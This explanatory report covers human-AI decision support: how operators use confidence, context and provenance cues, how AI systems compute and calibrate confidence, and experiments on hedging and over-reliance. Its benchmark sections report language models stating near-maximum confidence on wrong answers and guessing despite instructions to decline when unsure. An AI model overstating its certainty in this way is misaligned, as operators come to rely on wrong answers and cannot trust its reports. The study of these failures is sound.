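# Showing Operators an AI System's Confidence and Context Instead of Full Explanations

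## What an operator needs to know about an AI partner

Many organisations use AI systems to advise people rather than replace them. The system uses the data on a case to recommend an answer, which an operator accepts or rejects. The operator is the person who supervises the system or makes the final decision with its advice. Researchers in this field, often called human-AI teaming, study what the operator should see to follow good advice and catch bad advice. The system could show an explanation of why it gave its output, or it could show shorter signals: how confident it is, what conditions it is working under, where its data came from, and when a case needs a human decision.

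At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, for example, a deep-learning model called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can end in organ failure. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how hospital staff use these estimates. A tablet shows each patient as a coloured card: black for someone who already meets the criteria for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. A nurse in another part of the hospital monitors the cards, reads the chart of any patient with a black or red card, and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to start treatment.

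Suppose the card is red, but the physician has just seen the patient and attributed the laboured breathing to chronic lung disease. One Duke physician recalled that flare-ups of that disease caused many of the false alarms. Dismissing a correct alarm would delay the patient's treatment by hours, while acting on a false one would give the patient drugs for a condition they don't have. What should the physician learn from a short phone call?

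### Knowing the situation and knowing the system

Part of what an operator needs is situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written largely with military operations in mind, uses a 1988 definition with three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. A physician, for example, perceives a fast pulse and a raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), comprehends them as signs of a spreading infection or something else, and projects the patient's state a few hours ahead.

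The operator needs awareness of the AI system as well as of the patient, and there is uncertainty at every level of that awareness. The National Academies list missing, late or conflicting data at the level of perception, classification errors at the level of comprehension, and forecasting errors at the level of projection. The effect of an action is also uncertain, since a given treatment may not work even if the system correctly forecasts sepsis. A single percentage on a screen can refer to any of these uncertainties, and an operator who does not know which one may look for the problem in the wrong place.

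Operators also form a more lasting mental model of when the system errs. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats this model as a rule for deciding when to trust the AI. The system's actual error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. The Duke physician's remark about lung disease is a small mental model of this kind, a rule to be wary of a red card when the patient has that history.

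Bansal and colleagues built a game that shows the value of knowing when an AI fails. Players label boxes as defective or not, with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16, and working out the answer without the AI earns nothing, because the time it takes cancels the reward. A player who accepts everything averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a box, the same as a player who ignores the AI. But if the AI is always wrong on blue squares and right on everything else, a player who has learned this can accept its advice on the other boxes and average 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents.

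However, an operator's mental model can become outdated when the AI changes. In an example from the same paper, a doctor learns over a year that a system for predicting hospital readmission, 95% accurate overall, is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about them because the advice used to be reliable. People also don't readily learn an AI's weaknesses in the first place. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and never fully learned where a particular agent was strong or weak. A signal attached to each case could partly make up for these outdated or incomplete mental models.

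### Four signals and an explanation

The table applies each kind of signal, and an explanation, to the red card. The missing results and old readings are illustrations, not features of the Duke display.

| What the operator receives | Content | Example for the sepsis decision |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence cue | An estimate of how likely the system's present output is to be correct | The red card, or a percentage behind it |
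| Context cue | Information about the task and its surroundings that the system also uses | The patient's temperature, pulse and lactate |
| Provenance cue | The source, age, quality or coverage of the data behind the output | "Two blood results missing; vital signs 50 minutes old" |
| Decision-point alert | A call to attend to a moment when the operator must judge, approve, reject or take over | The nurse's phone call |
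| Explanation | An account of why the system gave the output | A mark beside the measurements that raised the risk most |

The card's colour is a coarse confidence cue because each colour covers a range of risks. Any confidence cue needs good calibration, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct at that confidence. It also needs good discrimination, meaning that it separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

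A lactate reading shown by itself is a context cue that the physician can use to form a view of the patient, but it becomes part of an explanation of the model when the display marks it as a driver of the risk score. TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University, marks measurements in this way. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software replaces each measurement in turn with the population average, checks how far the predicted risk moves, and puts a star beside the measurements that move it most. One emergency physician said that "[the system] can't help you with what it can't see," and neither kind of display includes what the physician sees at the bedside and the model does not receive.

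Operators need to know what data a score is based on, which is easy to overlook when the score looks definite. Duke's nurses felt uneasy about assessing high-risk patients whose records were still nearly empty, and often waited for more data before phoning. A less visible problem is that the data may reflect what clinicians already suspect. One Duke physician complained that ordering a blood culture, a test for infection, reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If that impression was right, the call repeated the physician's own suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives figures for this effect in another product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% when using data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.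 A physician who knew this would treat an alarm that followed a culture order as weak new evidence, however high the score.

### Reliance on the single case

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. The table's percentages come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. They are rounded shares of all trials for the participants who saw the plainest display.

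| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance (51%) | Under-reliance (24%) |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (14%) | Appropriate reliance (11%) |

These participants relied appropriately on the advice in 62% of trials. Accepting every piece of advice would have scored 75%, so the total alone is a poor measure of judgement. The richest display in the experiment raised the total to 67%, but participants who saw it caught less of the wrong advice (35%, against 44%) because they were more willing to accept advice in general. Anyone who reads a claim of improved reliance should check separately how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

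Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcome. Suppose two loan applications have identical details and the same AI recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would count the same choice by the loan officer as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would rather grade the officer's strategy, which should be to accept the recommendation when the AI's expected performance on the case is better than the officer's own. This standard is closer to the operator's position, since operators don't know the outcome when they decide. Experimenters do know the right answers, and most of them grade by outcome. The two standards should largely agree over many cases if the operator's expectations are sound, and the confidence and context signals are meant to improve those expectations.

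What an employer or a patient cares about is usually joint accuracy, the share of final decisions, made by the operator with the AI, that are correct. When it exceeds what either the person or the AI reaches alone, the pair has achieved complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors on a common set of cases:

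L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

where L is the measured error of each.

A hypothetical example from Fok and Weld shows that appropriate reliance on an AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Avery classifies images correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while their AI manages only 10%. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Avery's expected joint accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both rely on the AI equally well and achieve complementarity, meaning that each pair is more accurate than either member alone, but few people would want Blake's decisions. Ferrario and colleagues similarly object that two poor performers can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together. Complementarity also ignores the time and effort behind the gain, and it cannot guide an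 operator during a decision because assessing it requires the correct answers.

Designers often aim for trust rather than appropriate reliance, and measure it with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that such scores do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe case by case. In most of the studies, participants answered alone before they saw the AI's advice, so researchers could tell whether they had followed the AI or already agreed with it.

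There is also an arithmetical reason to focus on trust in each case rather than trust in the system overall. An operator who always trusts the AI ends up with the AI's accuracy, and one who never trusts it ends up with their own. An operator who accepts its advice at random in 70% of cases can expect an accuracy between the two. Whatever the operator's general level of trust, joint accuracy can exceed that of the better party only if the operator chooses well which cases to trust the AI on. General trust still matters because it affects whether people attend to a system at all. A confidence cue can't help if nobody opens the alert, and Mirugwe notes that staff at one American health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

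### Short signals or reasons

Researchers disagree about what best supports these case-by-case choices. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, place operators on a spectrum from loafing, where people let the machine do the thinking, through vigilance to opposition, where they refuse its help. They accept that transparency can make people more vigilant, but they don't equate transparency with explanation. Too much information can lead people to follow a mistaken model, and a confusing explanation can discourage them from using a good one. They write that confidence information, performance figures and dynamic task allocation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change, "may ultimately prove more useful to users than explanations". They want continuous performance figures, so that operators can compare the system's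 current performance with their own. Their wording is suitably cautious, since the argument rests on a review of other people's experiments.

Medicine offers some support for showing confidence and context instead of full explanations. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), by the team that built Sepsis Watch, points out that doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work. Doctors know how often a test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and they rely on regulators for the rest. Sepsis has no agreed definition and its mechanism is not fully understood, so it is unclear what a proper explanation of a sepsis score would contain. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS. The clinicians did not think that understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. One instead wanted to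 know about the model's provenance, specifically whether the patients in the validation study resembled those on the ward. These are opinions from a single hospital, though, and people are not always good judges of what would change their minds.

The opposing view is that operators need an AI's reasons, as human experts need one another's. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares a supporting AI to a radiologist, who writes a detailed report of the findings instead of giving only a diagnosis. The doctor who receives the report can verify it and combine it with other information about the patient. Reasons may also improve the operator's mental model of the AI. In a battle game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers had sabotaged an AI so that it stopped attacking under particular conditions, such as when an enemy was in the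 bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the fault knew when to switch the AI off and could also move their own units to prevent those conditions. A confidence figure might have warned them of the failure, but it would not have shown them how to avoid it.

The National Academies expect operators under heavy workload to rely on real-time displays and to absorb explanations before or after the event, when they have attention to spare. Explanations would then mostly help operators prepare for later cases.

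Under Fok and Weld's stricter condition, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. A list of influential factors is rarely enough to verify an answer, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. The starred lactate on a sepsis screen is more like the list than the highlighted path, and no display can prove what will happen to a patient in four hours. But a red card offers even less to check. The TREWS clinicians were not interested in the model's logic, but they did want to confirm its alarms by examining the patient. At their hospital, the developers had the system hold back each alert until there was a measurable sign of organ trouble to find.

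## How an AI system produces a confidence estimate

A physician who can't check the reasoning behind a red card can still ask how the system produced its confidence figure and how often predictions with that figure turn out to be right. Simple classifiers, groups of models and language models all produce confidence figures differently, and none of their methods guarantees that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

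### Class probabilities and votes

Many AI systems are classifiers, which assign each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will develop sepsis" and "will not". Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each input by a weight learned from past cases, adds the results into a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 1.4 gives 80%. A neural network usually ends with a similar step called softmax. The network computes a score for each class, raises e to each score, and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. Two classes with scores of 2.0 and 0.6 would get 80% and 20%. The system's confidence is the probability of the class it picks, so a sepsis risk of 5% means 95% confidence in "no sepsis".

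Training adjusts these probabilities to fit past cases, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they're accurate on new ones. Softmax also divides 100% among the model's classes, even when the input belongs to none of them.

An ensemble combines many models, and its confidence reflects how far they agree. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Each tree uses a series of questions to place a person in a group of similar people from the training data. If 18 of the 20 people in that group earned more than $80,000, the tree's probability is 90%, and the forest averages this figure over all its trees. A simpler ensemble uses the share of trees that predict the same class, so 80 trees out of 100 gives 80%. A single neural network can imitate an ensemble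 through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run so that repeated runs show how much the answer varies.

Behzad and colleagues also trained a separate decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong about a person. They reported the forest's accuracy for "similar individuals" instead of the forest's own probability. The tree predicted correctly only 66% of the time. They had trained it on people the forest had already seen in training. The forest was right 90% of the time on those people but 80% of the time on new people, so the tree probably missed some of the kinds of people the forest gets wrong.

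### Confidence from a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax probability for every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, the system has to combine the tokens' probabilities, for example by averaging them or by using entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

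These figures measure how likely a wording is, which isn't quite how likely the answer is to be true. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they give the same answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial providers often don't expose token probabilities, and that training on human feedback can distort them.

Developers can instead ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often it gives the same answer. Seven matching answers out of ten would give 70%. This works without access to the model's internals, but it takes ten runs, and the figure can only move in steps of ten points. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes agreement as a coarse statistic for that reason. Agreement can also mislead, since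 a model with a systematic error may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. Under the ConfidenceBench prompt, the model gives an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess among the four options. This takes only one run and works with any model. However, the number is generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the phrasing of the prompt. Small models do especially badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their tokens separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

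### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the average confidence there.

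Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It reports 90% confidence in 60 of them, of which 48 are correct, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are correct. Accuracy in the first group is 48/60 = 80%, ten percentage points below the stated confidence. In the second group, it is 24/40 = 60%, which matches the stated confidence.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

An ECE of 0.06 doesn't show whether the system was overconfident or underconfident. The value also depends on how researchers draw the bins, because a wide bin can combine overconfident and underconfident predictions whose errors cancel out.

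The system in this example was right 72 times out of 100. Suppose another system is also right 72% of the time but attaches "72%" to every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence cue can't help an operator tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same figure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers can push ECE towards zero in this way.

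The second system lacks discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the usual measure as a bet. If you drew one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one had the higher confidence, the measure is the share of such bets you would win, from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect separation. In the example with two confidence levels, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 38% of pairs, and the two are tied in another 48%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. The system that always displays 72% scores 0.5.

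Researchers call this measure AUROC or AUC, short for the area under a particular curve. The name can cause confusion because developers of medical models often report an AUROC for how well risk scores separate sick patients from healthy ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that this differs from how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They focus on the second measure, which improved people's decisions in their experiment.

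A third measure, the Brier score, depends on both properties. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Wrong answers raise the score more when confidence is higher. An error at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum that is averaged, while one at 60% adds 0.36.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

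Developers can often correct calibration after training without changing the model. Platt scaling, a common method, uses cases with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the system's raw scores into the observed rates of correct answers. In the example, recalibration would change every 90% to 80% and leave 60% unchanged.

| Displayed confidence | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
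|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as first produced | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.198 |
| 80% or 60%, after recalibration | 0 | 0.62 | 0.192 |
| 72% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |

Recalibration removes the calibration error but leaves discrimination at 0.62. The recalibration curve only rises, so the answers stay in the same order, and the 12 wrong answers previously shown at 90% still have the highest figure on the display. Li and Steyvers write that improving discrimination usually requires changing the model's design or training.

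Even training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalized inaccurate confidence. The reward was z − (c − z)², where z was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c was the stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore lost 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. ECE fell during training, but discrimination did not improve.

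Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence levels the model gives before training. At that stage, the three models they examined put fewer than 5% of their answers below 50% confidence. This kind of training rewards or penalises the model's own attempts, so it had little chance to reinforce low figures. The model mostly moved between a few high values, which was enough to bring average confidence closer to average accuracy.

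Their remedy is to first show the model a wider range of confidence figures. They have it attempt each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the overall success rate and that attempt's result, which counts as 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for a correct attempt and 30% for a wrong one. Five existing training methods produced better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks when applied after this stage, with about the same accuracy.

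### When conditions change

Recalibration relies on new cases resembling the ones developers used to fit the curve. Suppose the system in the example starts receiving harder cases, and its top group is right only 65% of the time. The display would keep showing 80% until someone collected new outcomes and noticed the drop. A hospital might discover this within weeks, but a bank might wait years to learn which borrowers default. A software update can also make the displayed percentages inaccurate, since the new version may give the same scores to different cases.

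Language models' confidence falls on harder material, but not far enough to show the operator how much accuracy has dropped. After Wang and colleagues trained their model with the confidence reward alone, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of difficulty by asking 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers checked against US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When the task became easier, they tended towards underconfidence. People show the same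 pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues' simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence, so confidence changes less than accuracy when a task gets harder or easier.

Both experiments varied the difficulty of the questions, not the hospital or the year, so they only approximate a system's move to a new setting. They suggest that an operator should trust a confidence figure less when the work has recently become harder, even if the figure has hardly changed.

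### How well language models' confidence tracks correctness

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. On the life-expectancy task, models that reason through a problem before answering were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

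ConfidenceBench gave 15 somewhat newer models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence each time would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that reports 100% confidence every time and is wrong on 37% of questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak basis for comparison.

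ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. With both leaders at 0.103, that claim rests on a difference of less than a thousandth. Their wider point, that accuracy and trustworthy confidence can come apart, has better support from the models that scored worse than honest guessing despite reasonable accuracy. On the unknowable questions the models erred on the side of caution, stating 25% although they were right considerably more often.

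*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (October 2026) tested newer models on questions from specialty-training examinations and descriptions of diagnostic cases. Its results show that a model can be fairly well calibrated and still give low confidence to many correct answers. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were slightly too low, with an ECE of 0.049 on one language version of the examination and 0.062 on the other. If the system had referred every answer below 90% to a doctor, the doctor would have received 37 answers in Spanish, of which three were wrong, and 45 in English, of which four were wrong. These included all but one of the model's errors, but the doctor would have reviewed 75 correct answers to find seven wrong ones. The study couldn't measure the model's discrimination because the model made only four errors in each language.

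Another model in the study, Microsoft-Decision-1, had the opposite profile. Its ECE was 0.331, a sign of marked overconfidence, but its discrimination was 0.811. An operator who took its percentages literally would accept too many wrong answers, but could still use them to decide which answers to check first. Recalibration could plausibly correct much of the overconfidence.

Discrimination on factual questions is usually modest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Most of those measurements predate the leading models of late 2026, so they may understate what current systems can do. The paper also simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold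 52% of its correct answers. At a discrimination of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the share would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. A threshold that catches most errors can therefore send an operator many correct answers to review.

### Guessing and declining to answer

A language model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions. The models have no search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate"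 is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The top models thus respond very differently to the same instruction to decline when unsure. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% in the original 2025 test, but Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October 2026, so the older figure is not directly comparable.

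The guessing rate leaves out every question a model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model was wrong on about 12% of questions. That implies a guessing rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%, but about 87% of the answers it gave were right, leaving aside partly correct responses. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 58% accuracy and a guessing rate of 11%, was wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, and about 93% of its answers were right. An operator using Carbon would see fewer wrong answers but would go without an answer far more often.

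Guessing and stated confidence are different measures. AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers or declines, but not how confident it is in each answer. A model that answered every question would have a guessing rate close to 100%, but it could still be perfectly calibrated if it gave a confidence of 20% for answers that were right one time in five. Another model could have a low guessing rate because it declined most of the questions it would get wrong, yet give 99% confidence for every answer, including the wrong ones. Its confidence cue would not help an operator find those errors.

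## How people interpret stated confidence

A confidence estimate affects a decision only through what the operator takes it to mean, and that depends partly on how the display presents it. Suppose a diagnostic system is 80% confident that a patient has sepsis. A designer could show this in several ways:

| Form | Example | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Sepsis: 80% confident" | Whether answers shown at 80% have been right 80% of the time |
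| Frequency | "Answers like this one are correct 8 times out of 10" | Whether this patient resembles the earlier ones |
| Label | "High confidence" | The range of percentages behind the label |
| Hedged sentence | "I'm fairly sure this is sepsis" | How much doubt the phrase expresses |
| Prediction set | "Sepsis or pneumonia; such sets contain the right answer 95% of the time" | Which of the two is more likely |

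The experiments below each tested one or two of these forms, on different tasks, so we can't use their results to rank the forms.

### What people assume without a confidence cue

Operators who see no confidence cue still form an impression of how confident the system is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another agent pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident the agent seemed. They believed they were watching a person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way. Participants rated the robot as more confident. The difference also appeared in a general knowledge quiz, though it shrank when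 the task was to recognise emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers traced the difference to people's beliefs about how capable each agent was.

People are also poor at inferring a language model's confidence from its prose. In the first experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

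In the second experiment, longer explanations made the other 179 participants more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. These models are now old, but better models won't necessarily remove the effect, because it comes from readers treating length as a sign of quality. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, and that people over-rely on wrong answers as a result.

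### Hedged sentences

A developer could match an answer's wording to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea in their second experiment, where explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the trials where the two agreed. On those trials, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between correct and incorrect answers than with the models' ordinary explanations.

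However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the topics, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much unless the operator can find a better one, for example by examining the patient or asking a colleague.

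*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions, and the fourth group had no AI. One of the three AI groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like…").

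First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 64% to 73%. General hedges raised it to 68%, but that increase was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, participants answered 33% of questions correctly with plain answers and 48% with first-person hedges. People without the AI got 65% of those same questions right, so over-reliance remained substantial even with hedging. The group without the AI also had the highest overall accuracy, at 74%.

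The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Extra checking pays off when the AI is wrong half the time, but it might not with a better AI. General hedges lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI got right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% on those it got wrong. If these effects stayed the same, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time:

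15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7) ≈ 0.57

The pronoun may matter because it changes what people think the doubt is about. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the general group. The general group more often thought that the sources conflicted or the question was hard. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Kim and colleagues caution that first-person wording could strengthen unjustified expressions of confidence in the same way.

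Random hedges can only make people more careful in general. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested hedges that appeared on particular answers for a reason in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 210 participants judged recorded moves in a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI chose. The AI, GPT-4.1, was right on about 36% of the moves. Each participant saw one of five displays and chose whether to accept each move or intervene.

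| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Added description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description let them compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for. In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no working system could do. Hedges placed this way helped participants distinguish right from wrong moves about as well as seeing the board did.

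The fourth display used the same phrases but placed them according to the AI's own uncertainty, which had a discrimination of 0.5 on these moves. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the 13 correct flagged moves fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, participants judged moves no better than with the description alone, and possibly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Designers should therefore measure how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before adding hedges.

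### Percentages, labels and frequencies

Numbers are more precise than phrases such as "fairly sure", but Kim and colleagues note that people, even experts, often misread them. Labels such as "high" and "low" are a compromise. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues chose labels for their experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) because there is no agreement on what a percentage means in words. Earlier researchers had treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another.

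When a system shows a label instead of a percentage, the designer, rather than the operator, decides how much confidence is enough. If "high" starts at 80%, an answer at 81% gets the same label as one at 99% but a different label from one at 79%. The best cut-off depends on how serious a mistake would be. A 20% chance of sepsis may be enough reason to order a blood test, but a physician who sees only "low" could easily dismiss it.

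A frequency gives the same number as a percentage but also makes clear that it is a count of cases. "Correct 8 times out of 10" naturally leads the operator to ask which ten cases. Behzad and colleagues' income predictor partly answered that question by reporting its accuracy for similar individuals. Some evidence suggests that formats people can count make them think harder. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Prabhudesai and colleagues showed the uncertainty in a house valuation as a quantile dot plot, a chart in which each dot stands for an equally likely value. The dots led participants to slow down and think more analytically. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that people understood the odds better than they would have from a percentage.

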